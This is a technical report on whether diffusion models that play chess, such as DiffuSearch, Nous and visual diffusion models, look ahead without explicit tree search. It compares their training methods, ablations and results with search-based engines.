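# Whether diffusion models plan ahead without explicit search

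## How denoising models choose moves, and what would count as planning

A diffusion model, or denoising model, is a neural network that learns to recover clean data from corrupted data. To generate something new, it starts with fully corrupted data, such as an image of pure static or a row of blanks, and refines it over several passes. Many image and video generators work this way, and so do some language models. Researchers have also trained denoising models to play board games such as chess, where the model receives a position and generates the next move in the same way. Some of these models find moves whose benefit only becomes clear several moves later.

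Chess programs have usually chosen moves by search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined huge numbers of continuations before each move, and later neural engines still pair a network with a search procedure. A denoising model doesn't run a search procedure when it plays. Whether it still looks ahead depends on how it turns noise into a move.

### Filling in blanks

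Masked diffusion works on tokens, the discrete units (words, word fragments, chess moves) that language models read and write. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the usual recipe, which they used to train a language model with eight billion parameters. For each training text, a program draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability $t$. The network reads what is left and outputs, for all the blanks at once, a probability for every token that could stand there. Each text then adds a loss of

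$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in B}\log p(w_i\mid \tilde{w}),$$

where $B$ is the set of blanked positions, $w_i$ the true token at position $i$ and $\tilde{w}$ the text with its blanks. Training minimizes the average of this loss over many texts and many draws of $t$. In words, the network pays a penalty whenever it gives the true token behind a blank a low probability. The factor $1/t$ keeps texts with many blanks from dominating. Because $t$ varies, the same network learns to restore one missing token and to restore a whole page.

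Generation starts with every token blank. In each denoising step, the network predicts all the blanks in one pass, and the program keeps some predictions and blanks the rest again. When the noise level drops from $t$ to $s$, it blanks a fraction $s/t$ of the predictions. Choosing these at random would match the training process most closely, but Nie and colleagues also try keeping the most probable predictions and redoing the others. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, instead writes one token at a time from left to right and never revises.

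A chess puzzle from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, makes a small example. White wins only by putting a knight on g6. A pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Suppose a masked model receives the board as fixed tokens, followed by three blanks for White's move, Black's reply and White's next move, and fills one blank per step. With invented probabilities, a run might look like this:

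| Pass | White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | knight to g6, 40% | pawn takes, 45% | rook to h4, 60% | rook to h4 |
| 2 | knight to g6, 70% | pawn takes, 85% | filled | pawn takes |
| 3 | knight to g6, 98% | filled | filled | knight to g6 |

The move to play is filled in last, after its follow-up, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that order. In another run, the knight move could have the highest probability in the first pass and be filled in first. The other two moves could then have influenced it only within that pass.

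A model's *generated continuation* is the later moves and board positions it produces together with its next move, and the *horizon* is the number of future moves the continuation covers. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffuSearch, a masked diffusion model for chess that uses 20 denoising steps and generates the intermediate boards between the moves.

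### Removing noise from a picture

With images the corruption is gradual. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, adapted an image-editing model and a video model to play chess from pictures of the board. The image model's training target is the same picture with the best move drawn on it: a blue tint on the square the piece leaves, a red tint on the square where it lands. Training mixes this target $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

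$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon,$$

so that $\sigma=0$ is the clean picture and $\sigma=1$ is pure static. The network sees the mixture and the unmarked board, and it learns to predict $v=\epsilon-x_0$, the direction from the clean picture to the noise. From its prediction follows a *clean-output estimate*, $\hat{x}_0 = x_\sigma - \sigma v$, which is the model's current guess at the finished picture. Each denoising step moves the noisy picture part of the way toward that guess. The image model normally takes 20 steps. Afterward a simple program picks the bluest and the reddest square. That program knows no chess rules, so an illegal move counts as a failure.

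Razlighi and colleagues work through a toy case with three candidate moves, A, B and C. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each move tints a single square. At $\sigma=1$ the input is all noise and holds no information about the move, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average picture, with A's square at half strength, B's at 0.3 and C's at 0.2. If the 20 steps are equal, the first leaves a mixture of 95% noise and 5% average picture. If that noise happens to look a little like B's tint, the next estimate leans toward B, the next step adds more of B, and the lean grows until only one move is left at the last step. Over many runs, the model chooses A about 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A *one-step readout* instead stops after the first pass and picks the move with the strongest tint, which is A every time.

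The image model draws only its next move, while the video model also generates a continuation of the game. The video model draws a marked move, then the board after it, then the reply, and so on for up to eight moves.

Planning by denoising is older than either chess system. In 2022 Michael Janner, Yilun Du, Joshua Tenenbaum and Sergey Levine introduced Diffuser, a model for control tasks that denoises a whole trajectory of states and actions at once, so that sampling from the model and planning with it are nearly the same. Diffuser learned which trajectories were plausible and needed a separate guidance function to steer it toward good ones, whereas the chess models learn the best moves directly from examples.

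### What a search does

Explicit search is a procedure outside the network that enumerates moves, simulates their results and compares them. The version that matters most here is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions from the current one. Each round has four stages, which *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) lists as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation:

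1. *Selection.* The program walks down the tree from the current position, picking a promising move at each branch.
2. *Expansion.* At the edge of the tree it adds a new position.
3. *Simulation.* It estimates who is winning there. Older programs played the game out to the end; programs modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero ask a value network for a number.
4. *Backpropagation*, or backup. It carries the estimate back along the path and updates the averages and visit counts of the moves it passed through.

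After a fixed number of rounds the program plays a move on the strength of the visit counts. In the AlphaZero version, which Ye and colleagues set out in full, selection takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

Here $Q_a$ is the move's average result so far, $n_a$ is its visit count, $n$ is the total visit count of all the moves from the same position, and $c$ is a constant. $P_a$ is the move's probability under the network's *policy*, its probability distribution over the available moves. Suppose the policy gives 0.60 to capturing a rook and 0.05 to giving up the queen, the capture's average result stays at 0.10, and $c$ is 1. The early rounds all visit the capture. After 21 visits its score has dropped to 0.225, while the untried sacrifice has risen to 0.229, so the next round visits the sacrifice. If a round then reaches a checkmate that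 follows the sacrifice, backup raises the sacrifice's average result and later rounds visit it more often. A search can therefore favor a move that the policy rated unlikely, because it visits the positions that follow.

Razlighi and colleagues' models use no search of this kind when they play. Each call draws one sample of noise and runs a fixed number of denoising steps, without an engine or rule program. But search does contribute to the training data. An engine verified the solutions to their training puzzles, and Ye and colleagues used an engine to label every training position. Because the network learns from the results of other programs' search, a strong move alone is weak evidence that the network itself looks ahead.

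That engine is Stockfish, a searching program far stronger than any human player, and "correct" in this literature mostly means "what Stockfish prefers". A *ply* is one move by one player. Chess papers often call this a "move", so their "third move" is White's second. A *puzzle* is a position with a single winning move, annotated with the best line of play for both sides, the *principal variation*. Most of the puzzles in these experiments come from the website Lichess. When Razlighi and colleagues checked their test puzzles with Stockfish 19, its top choice matched the published answer 99.8% of the time. *Elo ratings* measure playing strength from results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Lichess rates its puzzles on a similar scale, treating each attempt as a game between solver and puzzle. Elo ratings are only meaningful within one pool of players,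 so ratings from two papers' private tournaments can't be compared.

### Look-ahead, search and patterns

*Look-ahead* means using information about specific later moves or positions to choose the present move. *Implicit search* also requires the model to look ahead along several alternatives and compare them internally. A *pattern-based choice* uses only features of the present position that correlated with good moves in training. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network can learn to favor forks from their geometry, without representing the capture that follows.

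The difference between the first two notions matters when interpreting experiments. Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine, with its search switched off. They found that it looks ahead along one line of play, but said they had not tested whether it compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Interfering with the squares relevant to one line often made the network switch to the other. That is some evidence for implicit search, though the network could also have fallen back on its second-best move without having compared the two.

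One queen sacrifice is hard to classify under these definitions. In a test position from Razlighi and colleagues, White can take an undefended rook with the queen. The image model instead plays the queen to f7, giving check and offering the queen for nothing. Black declines and moves the king into the corner. Given a picture of the new position, the model offers the queen again, on f8. A black rook takes it, and a white rook recaptures with checkmate. The model chose each move without first drawing any later ones.

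Suppose the network gave up its queen because the position resembled earlier ones where that worked. It trained on three million puzzles, and mates of this type are common. By the definitions, this choice is pattern-based, however deep the combination, because the rook's later arrival on f8 did not influence it. Moving White's rook one file over would show the difference from planning, since a network relying on general resemblance might still throw away its queen.

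However, resemblance comes in degrees. A pattern that registers whether the white rook covers f8, whether Black has to capture and whether the king has a way out already contains most of the information in the later moves. One could reasonably say that enough patterns of that kind are look-ahead. The definition can settle the question only if something inside the model, or in its output, represents the later move, and changing it changes the choice. Playing strength alone is not enough. On puzzles that Lichess tags as sacrifices, the video model finds the right move 47.9% of the time, against 16.4% for copying the move from the most similar training position. This rules out the crudest kind of resemblance, the recall of whole boards, but the model could still be using learned patterns.

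Besides playing sacrifices it has not worked out, a network can fail to play one that it has, in some sense, worked out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network favors the winning move but the final output favors another. Sacrifices make up 87.3% of these puzzles. The signs of look-ahead are present inside the network as usual, but the last layers override them in favor of a safer move.

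### Implicit planning, and a model that writes its line down

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning in two parts, based on work on language models that write rhymes. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later goal, such as the rhyme word "rabbit", before it starts the line. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words leading up to the goal. The planning is *implicit* if the representation is in the model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, and *explicit* if it is in the output. In chess, a model would plan forward by representing the rook's mate on h4, and backward by choosing the knight move because of that mate.

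The labels "implicit" and "explicit" fit badly when a model generates a continuation along with its move. Ye and colleagues call what DiffuSearch does implicit search because no outside procedure compares moves. By the rhyme definition, its planning would be explicit because the future line is in the output. The intermediate steps are even harder to classify. A guess of "rook to h4" in the first pass is an output of that pass. If the program keeps the guess, it becomes an input to the next pass. If the program blanks it out again, it leaves no trace, but the network may have used it internally while predicting the knight move. Since the two labels describe models that write each token once, it is more useful to ask where a denoising model holds information about the later move and whether its choice depends on that information.

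### Where look-ahead could happen

It could sit in any of three places. Information might build up across denoising steps, with rough guesses about the future in early passes correcting the move in later ones. The work might lie in the generated continuation, so that the model plays the first move of a line because of how the line goes on. Or the network might do everything inside a single pass, in its layers, having learned to in training. These accounts predict different results when an experimenter interferes with the model:

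| Place | Fewer denoising steps | Continuation removed or altered | Activations altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across denoising steps | Worse moves, above all in long combinations | Depends on whether the steps pass information through the continuation | A change in an early pass reaches the move through later passes |
| In the generated continuation | Worse moves, if the line needs several steps to become accurate | The first move changes to suit the new line | Changes at the positions of later moves alter the first move |
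| Inside one network pass | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Changing the activations that carry a later move alters the choice in the same pass |

A model could use more than one of these places, and the tests separate the accounts less cleanly than the table suggests. The activation column separates them least well, since every computation runs through activations. Researchers learn more by finding which pass and which positions matter. To do this, they use probes, small classifiers that read a fact such as a future move from the activations, and activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input. For the continuation column, comparing models trained with and without a continuation isn't enough. Learning to write future moves may improve how a network evaluates positions in general, so the model trained with a continuation can play better even if it ignores the line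 it writes. To test whether the model uses that line, researchers can change it while keeping the trained network fixed.

Blanks can also contribute to the computation without ever being filled in. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, compared a standard masked model, in which every blank can draw on the network's provisional representations of the other blanks, with one in which each blank sees only the tokens already in place. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles. The blanks evidently serve as workspace within a single pass, although the two models were trained separately and part of the gap may come from training. In chess, deleting the blanks for future moves would therefore remove both this workspace and the place where the model writes out those moves, and a drop in accuracy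 would not show which loss caused it.

Finally, a model might succeed without look-ahead in any of these settings. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, use a star-shaped graph, a center with several arms, and ask for the path from the center to the tip of one arm. A model that writes the path forward must look ahead along the arm's whole length to choose the right first step, but if it starts at the target, it can follow the arm inward without meeting a fork. A masked model can fill in its blanks in that backward order. This shortcut is a plausible alternative to planning in mazes, though it is harder to see how it would work in chess puzzles, which don't give the final position.

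## The view that denoising a future line replaces search

Tree search improves the choice of a move by examining what could follow it. Ye and colleagues argue that a network can get the same benefit by generating its next move and the moves after it as one sequence, and refining them together. They tested this with DiffuSearch, a model with only seven million parameters. Trained on the same games, it plays far better than a network that predicts the next move directly, with or without Monte Carlo tree search added to that network. These results are the main evidence for the view that look-ahead happens in the generated continuation.

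"Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion" argues that search helps a policy by repeatedly using information about future positions to correct the next move. Doing this with an outside program is slow, because the program has to call a value network for every simulated position, and if that network is inaccurate, its errors add up. A masked model could avoid both problems through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens in a transformer, the standard network for sequences. In an autoregressive model, each token draws only on the tokens to its left, so the first move cannot depend on the reply that comes after it. In DiffuSearch, attention runs both ways, so the blank for the first move can draw on the reply and the boards in between, while the reply draws on the first move.

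### Training on Stockfish's lines

DiffuSearch represents a line of play as alternating boards and moves, a format that Ye and colleagues call state-action-state. The sequence starts with the given position, written as a string of 77 characters, followed by the move to play, the resulting board, the reply, the next board and so on. Each of the 1,968 possible moves has its own token. The usual horizon is 4, counting the move to play, so the model fills in four moves and the three boards between them. In one training example, White pushes a pawn to d4, Black's pawn takes it, White's knight recaptures, and Black brings out a knight.

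To make the training data, Ye and colleagues took positions from Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 choose the best move, then the best reply, and so on to the end of the line. This produced about 660,000 lines from 10,000 games and about 6.6 million from 100,000 games. Because every line shows best play by both sides from the given position, the network never trains on a line that starts with a mistake and shows how the opponent exploits it, whereas much of a tree search consists of examining such lines.

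Training works much as in the language model of Nie and colleagues, except that the program never blanks the given board. The noise level $t$ runs from 1, with few blanks, to $T=20$, where everything after the given board is blank. In the loss, a different weight takes the place of $1/t$:

$$\lambda_t = 1-\frac{t-1}{T}.$$

A blank thus has a weight of 1 at noise level 1, 0.55 at level 10 and 0.05 at level 20. Under the more common weight of $1/t$, these would be 1, 0.1 and 0.05. If the number of blanks is proportional to $t$, $1/t$ weighting makes every noise level count about equally in total. DiffuSearch's weight shifts training toward lines that are about half blank, where the network has to infer a move from scattered parts of the future.

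To choose a move, DiffuSearch fills in roughly 250 blank tokens over 20 denoising steps. At each step it keeps the most probable predictions and blanks the rest again. It blanks 95% of the tokens after the first step, 90% after the second and none after the last, so it keeps about a dozen more each time. Ye and colleagues call this *easy-first decoding* and found that it works better than keeping tokens at random. The easiest tokens to predict are probably squares that stay the same, since a move changes only a few characters of the board. If so, the program would tend to fill in moves later, when parts of the future boards are already in place.

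### Picking a line instead of a move

A model that generates whole lines could choose its move $a$ in position $s$ in two ways. It could add up, for each move, the probabilities of all the futures $z$ that might follow, and play the move with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_z p(a,z\mid s).$$

Or it could look for the single most probable combination of a move and a future, and play the move that begins it:

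$$\arg\max_{a,z}\; p(a,z\mid s).$$

DiffuSearch aims for the most probable future line. A chess position has about 31 legal moves on average, so four plies already make more than 900,000 lines, and Ye and colleagues consider summing over all possible lines intractable.

The two rules can favor different moves. Suppose a check leaves Black only one reply, and the model assigns the resulting future a probability of 0.3. A quiet move leaves Black three sensible replies, each leading to a future with a probability of 0.2, and other moves share the remaining 0.1. Summing over each move's futures favors the quiet move, by 0.6 to 0.3, while picking the single most probable future favors the check, by 0.3 to 0.2.

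These probabilities estimate which line Stockfish would produce, not how good a move is. In the example, the model rates the quiet move as twice as likely as the check to be Stockfish's choice. The line rule still selects the check, because a forcing move's probability is split among fewer continuations. Ye and colleagues defend the rule as a way of comparing moves by the best future each one allows, but the rule compares those futures by likelihood, whereas a tree search compares them by their result for the player.

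The sum is also easier to get than the number of lines suggests, because the network doesn't have to list them. When everything after the given board is blank, the network minimizes its loss by giving each possible token its probability given that board alone. For the first move, this probability is the sum over all futures. In the example, a well-trained network would put 0.6 on the quiet move in its first pass. The move that DiffuSearch plays 20 steps later follows neither rule exactly. The published algorithm samples tokens from the network's probabilities, and easy-first decoding commits to tokens one batch at a time, so it can miss the line that is most probable as a whole.

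### Results against players with and without search

Ye and colleagues compared DiffuSearch with several players built on the same transformer design. One, which they call the one-step policy, predicts only the next move. Another adds a tree search to that policy, with 100 simulations and a second network that evaluates positions. A third rates every legal move with an action-value network and plays the one rated best. In the table, "puzzles" is the share of 10,000 puzzles in which the player found every move of the solution, and "moves" is the share of about 62,500 test positions in which it chose the same move as Stockfish.

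| Player | Elo, 10,000 games | Puzzles | Moves | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-move policy | 1075 | 3.95% | 22.10% | 1467 | 20.83% | 36.58% |
| Policy with 100 simulations | 1186 | 6.85% | 27.34% | 1469 | 20.71% | 38.05% |
| Action-value network | 1294 | 12.74% | 31.50% | 1521 | 24.25% | 39.76% |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.49% | 41.31% | 1995 | 58.46% | 48.66% |

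With 10,000 training games, DiffuSearch is 542 Elo points ahead of the policy with search, which corresponds to an expected score of about 96%. It also solves more puzzles than the action-value network trained on ten times as many games. On one puzzle rated above 1800, DiffuSearch sacrifices a rook, and its generated line contains the follow-up. The next-move policy plays directly for checkmate and allows a counterattack by the enemy queen.

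### What the boards contribute

The format makes an enormous difference. Ye and colleagues trained models on the 10,000 games with different kinds of output and measured how often the first move matched Stockfish's:

| Output | Autoregressive model | DiffuSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 22.10% | – |
| Four moves | 26.62% | 15.07% |
| Four moves with the boards between them | 27.39% | 41.31% |
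| Next move, then only boards | 24.93% | 41.19% |
| Four moves with win estimates | 25.92% | 17.63% |
| Moves, win estimates and boards | 25.59% | 40.69% |

When DiffuSearch generates future moves without boards, it is less accurate than a network that predicts only the next move. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting later moves in chess. Adding the boards between moves raises accuracy from 15.07% to 41.31%. Keeping the boards but leaving out the later moves barely lowers accuracy, which makes sense because each move can be inferred from the boards before and after it.

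Training on random boards and moves brought almost no gain over the next-move policy, so the extra room that boards give the network isn't enough on its own to explain why they help. It may still contribute, since each extra board adds 77 tokens, and He and colleagues found that blanks serve as workspace in logic puzzles.

The last row is more awkward for the search interpretation. A tree search depends on evaluations of the positions it reaches, but DiffuSearch does not benefit from having Stockfish's win estimates in the line. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the training lines contain only best play. If so, the model has no evaluations of bad alternatives to compare with those of good moves. Its look-ahead would then follow one plausible line, without the comparison between alternatives that this report's definition of implicit search requires.

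A second ablation keeps the state-action-state lines fixed and changes the training method. Predicting the whole line at once reached 20.61%, slightly below the next-move policy. Autoregressive training reached 27.39%, and diffusion with Gaussian noise, the kind that image models use, reached 31.91%. Corrupting tokens by replacing them with random ones reached 40.08%, and masked diffusion scored between 39.07% and 41.31% depending on the weight $\lambda_t$. The choice of weight therefore changes the score by about two points, while discrete corruption beats the alternatives by at least seven. The network evidently learns something from training on partly filled lines that it doesn't learn from the lines alone.

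### Depth and time

Ye and colleagues extended DiffuSearch's lookahead by adding 80 tokens to the line for each ply. They trained a separate model for each length. They also trained a single model on lines of one to four moves and ran it at every length. The table gives the accuracy of the first move, again with 10,000 games.

| Future moves after the first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
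| Separate models | 23.36% | 37.35% | 38.82% | 41.31% | 39.34% | 40.87% | 41.04% | 41.69% |
| Single model | 34.71% | 38.11% | 37.41% | 36.99% | 36.78% | 36.02% | 34.56% | 32.72% |

For the separate models, adding a single future board and reply gains 14 points, and the next six plies together add little more than four. This pattern is strange if denoising replaces search, because many chess combinations only produce an advantage on the second or third move. It would make more sense if the network mainly learned from the first extra board how a move changes a position.

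The tree search did worse still. Ye and colleagues ran it with up to 400 simulations, but its accuracy stopped improving after about 50, at an average depth of around four plies. Its time per move kept rising because each simulation calls the value network again. DiffuSearch became only slightly slower with longer lines because it uses 20 denoising steps regardless of the line's length. Each step takes more compute, though, as the sequence grows from 168 tokens with one future move to 648 with seven.

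The comparison wrongly treats depth as the same thing in both systems. A tree with an average depth of four contains many lines and their refutations, while a generated continuation of four moves contains only one line. DiffuSearch is fast partly because it doesn't write out the alternatives, and the dispute is about whether it considers them internally.

### How good was the search it beat?

Adding 100 simulations to the policy trained on 100,000 games raised its rating by two points, a very small gain for a search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 400 simulations added hundreds of points to both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an even larger gain from a much larger search, for a network trained by self-play. The ratings come from different pools, so only each network's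 gain from search is meaningful.

| Network | Policy alone | With search | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuSearch's baseline, 10,000 games | 1075 | 1186 | 100 |
| DiffuSearch's baseline, 100,000 games | 1467 | 1469 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 400 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 400 |
| Self-play network | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 |

The value network is probably the cause. A value network can be tested without search by having it rate the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best rating. AlphaZero's and Leela's value networks play better this way than their policies do, with Elo ratings of 1992 and 2418. The value network in the DiffuSearch experiments plays worse than its policy, by 47 Elo points when trained on 10,000 games and by 389 when trained on 100,000. Ten times as much data raised the policy's agreement with Stockfish by 14 percentage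 points and the value network's by only 7. A search that relies on such evaluations will often reject a good move in favor of a worse one.

The search settings fit this explanation. The constant $c$ in the selection formula controls how readily the search tries moves to which the policy assigns low probability, and Ye and colleagues found that a very small value, 0.1, worked best on held-out positions. In the earlier queen sacrifice example, where $c$ was 1, the search first tried the sacrifice after 21 visits to the capture. With $c=0.1$ it takes 424 visits, so a search of 100 simulations never tries the sacrifice. Broad exploration presumably did more harm than good when the evaluations were this unreliable.

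Ye and colleagues attribute the stagnation to errors in the value network. Their comparison is fair in that all the players learned from the same games, and it shows that DiffuSearch makes much better use of a small dataset. It doesn't show that generating a line can replace a search that uses a good value network. Testing that would require training both on enough data for search to work properly, and no such comparison exists.

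### More supervision, or look-ahead?

Each training line for DiffuSearch contains four of Stockfish's moves and three future boards, while the next-move policy gets only one move. Some of DiffuSearch's advantage could therefore come from the extra supervision alone.

The autoregressive model trained on the same lines is a good control for the effect of extra supervision. It writes the first move before the rest of the line, so the later moves can improve its choice only through training. It gained about 5 points over the next-move policy, while DiffuSearch gained 19. If extra supervision helps both kinds of model equally, it accounts for roughly a quarter of DiffuSearch's gain.

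The single model in the depth table suggests that extra supervision explains more of the advantage than the autoregressive control implies, perhaps because masked training also requires the network to recover a move from what comes after it. With no future tokens, that model still matches Stockfish 34.71% of the time, against 23.36% for a model trained only on next moves. It has nowhere to write a continuation in this setting, so the 11-point gain must come from training, apart from any part due to the two models encoding token positions differently. Letting it write one future board and reply adds another 3.4 points, and longer lines add less. Razlighi and colleagues likewise found that training their video model on whole lines improved its first move, from 21.4% to 24.6%, and traced the gain in a related maze task to training.

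Some of the advantage remains unexplained. The separate model with the usual horizon of 4 reaches 41.31%, well above the single model's best result. But all of the separate model's training was at one length, so the difference can't be attributed to the continuation alone.

### Small models and large ones

DiffuSearch's strength is modest compared with that of chess networks that don't generate future moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained action-value transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move in each position, using 15.3 billion evaluations from 10 million games. Their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, solves 88.9% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, while DiffuSearch solves 58.46% of the same set. Their largest, with 270 million parameters, solves 95.4%. These networks evaluate each legal move separately, but a network can do nearly as well in a single pass. The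 191-million-parameter network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) solves 93.5% by playing the top move of its policy.

So a network can become very good at chess tactics without writing out a line of moves. This doesn't refute Ye and colleagues, who acknowledge that they had far less data. But denoising a line may help a network learn faster from few games, and that advantage may disappear when there are many.

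Their own results are mixed. Between 10,000 and 100,000 training games, DiffuSearch's lead over the next-move policy in matching Stockfish's moves shrank from 19 points to 12. If both models' trends continued, the policy would catch up at around five million games, half of what Ruoss and colleagues used. On puzzles, though, the lead grew slightly, from 35.5 to 37.6 points, and larger versions of DiffuSearch kept improving where larger next-move policies didn't. Two dataset sizes are too few to extrapolate from confidently, and puzzle scores are an imperfect guide to playing strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) fine-tuned a chess network on puzzles alone, which improved its tactics but lowered its rating by roughly 260 Elo points.

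*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) surveys recent chess models and finds that engines that combine a good evaluation with deep search are far stronger than any model without it.

### Nous and its critic

The most ambitious successor to DiffuSearch is Nous, a chess engine from the company Pebblebed. Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous* says the engine "does not search at all" and instead generates a whole line, evaluates it and rewrites it. *Nous* (Daggupati, 2026), Pebblebed's technical report, gives the details. Nous plays publicly on Lichess, but Pebblebed measured the other figures itself.

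Nous is a masked diffusion model with 55 million parameters. Its lines contain five moves, each followed by the resulting board, totaling 441 tokens. It trained first on human games and then on lines of best play from Stockfish, with master games, openings and tactics added later. Leaving out the intermediate boards lowered next-move accuracy from 30.2% to 21.2%. Daggupati also reports that an early version weighted the loss so heavily toward nearly complete lines that it barely learned to start from blanks. Its validation error looked good, but it generated no legal moves.

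After roughly 2,000 games, Nous had a Lichess rating of about 1600 in blitz, a fast form of chess. This rating is a poor guide to how Nous compares with DiffuSearch, whose ratings of 1728 and 1995 come from private tournaments. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but 2299 in an engine tournament.

The denoising model doesn't choose Nous's moves alone. It assigns a probability to every legal first move, and a program selects the most probable ones as candidates, along with all checks and captures. The program then works out the position after each candidate, and a *critic*, a value network that shares most of its layers with the denoising model, evaluates it. The program keeps the model's most probable move unless the critic rates another candidate higher by a set margin. Rule-based guards then check for mate,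 stalemate, repetition, the fifty-move rule and losing exchanges of pieces. The guards are there because the model on its own leaves pieces undefended, misses mates in one and repeats moves in winning positions until the game is drawn.

With all its components enabled, Nous wins 97% of its games against Stockfish at its weakest setting and 88% at the next weakest. Without the critic's selection and the guards, it scores 39% and 35%.

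The full engine uses explicit search as defined here, because a program outside the network lists moves, works out the resulting positions and compares them. This search is only one ply deep and covers only some of the moves. Researchers label such methods differently. Ruoss and colleagues describe their action-value networks as using no explicit search, Ye and colleagues count the same method as search of depth one, and Miłosz and colleagues speak of "almost eliminating" search. Under any of these labels, the 97% is the result for the combination, and 39% is the figure relevant to denoising.

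Even so, only part of the drop from 97% to 39% comes from losing look-ahead that the outside program supplied. Nous's input contains the current board but no record of earlier positions, so the network cannot detect that a position is about to repeat. A guard against repetition supplies this missing history without doing any search. Pebblebed removed the selection and the guards together, so how much of the drop is due to each is unknown.

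An experiment by Daggupati bears more directly on whether denoising makes search redundant. The critic ranked candidate moves by the opponent's most damaging reply, which amounts to a two-ply search. With the original critic, Nous did 20 points worse over 75 games, although the same critic was useful for vetoing blunders. After retraining cut the critic's average error by about half, ranking by the worst reply gained 10.7 points over 150 games. The reversal supports the suspicion that a poor value network spoiled the tree search in Ye and colleagues' comparison. It also suggests that Nous's denoising had not made explicit search redundant, because searching just two plies improved the engine's play.

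## The view that look-ahead is learned in training and denoising only reads it out

Nous and DiffuSearch generate a line of future moves along with each move. The image model that Razlighi and colleagues trained draws only the next move, yet it finds the right first move in most of their chess puzzles. They conclude that the network acquires its look-ahead in training. On this view, the first denoising step already gives a probability for every candidate move, and the later steps only sample one according to those probabilities. Any look-ahead must then happen within a single pass of the network.

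### Chess puzzles as pictures

Razlighi and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose generators, the image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 and the video generator Wan2.2. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels shows the board from White's side, without coordinates. For the image model, a short text prompt specifies which side is to move and how to mark the answer. Neither model's input contains the rules.

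The training target is the first move of each puzzle's solution. The three million training puzzles and the 10,000 test puzzles come from different games. The test puzzles cover eight rating bands, from below 1000 to above 2500. Each model saw every training puzzle once. The video model trained on lines of moves from the same puzzles, which run up to eight plies and average 3.6.

The image model solves 56.0% of the test puzzles with its usual 20 denoising steps and 62.5% with a single step, although the single-step picture is a faint blend of several moves. By comparison, choosing a random legal move solves 5.5%, and copying the move from the most similar training position solves 18.6%.

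### Why the first guess is an average

The blend follows from the training loss. During training, the network receives a noisy picture $x_\sigma$ and the board $c$, and the loss is the squared error of its prediction of $v=\epsilon-x_0$. Many combinations of clean picture and noise could have produced the same noisy picture. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average over those combinations. In the same way, the best guess for a number that is 0 or 1 with equal chance is 0.5, by this measure. An ideal network therefore predicts

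$$v^\star=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon-x_0\mid x_\sigma,c].$$

Rearranging the mixing formula $x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)x_0+\sigma\epsilon$ gives $\epsilon-x_0=(x_\sigma-x_0)/\sigma$, so

$$v^\star=\frac{x_\sigma-\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_\sigma,c]}{\sigma}.$$

Putting this into the clean-output estimate leaves

$$\hat{x}_0=x_\sigma-\sigma v^\star=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_\sigma,c].$$

At every noise level, then, the estimate is the average of all finished pictures that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by their probabilities. At $\sigma=1$ the noisy picture is pure noise, so only the board matters:

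$$\hat{x}_0=\sum_m I_m\,\pi(m\mid c).$$

Here $I_m$ is the picture with move $m$ drawn on it, and $\pi(m\mid c)$ is that move's probability on this board. The pieces look the same in every $I_m$, so only the tints blend. If the moves starting from one square have a total probability of 0.6, that square comes out blue at 60% strength, whatever the noise.

Each puzzle has one right answer, so a network that had learned the puzzles perfectly would give that answer a probability of 1 and draw a single full-strength mark in its first step. The blends appear because the network is imperfect, and the probabilities $\pi$ represent its uncertainty. But the proof is about an ideal network, so it doesn't guarantee that an imperfect one will blend its candidates in the same proportions in which it later samples them.

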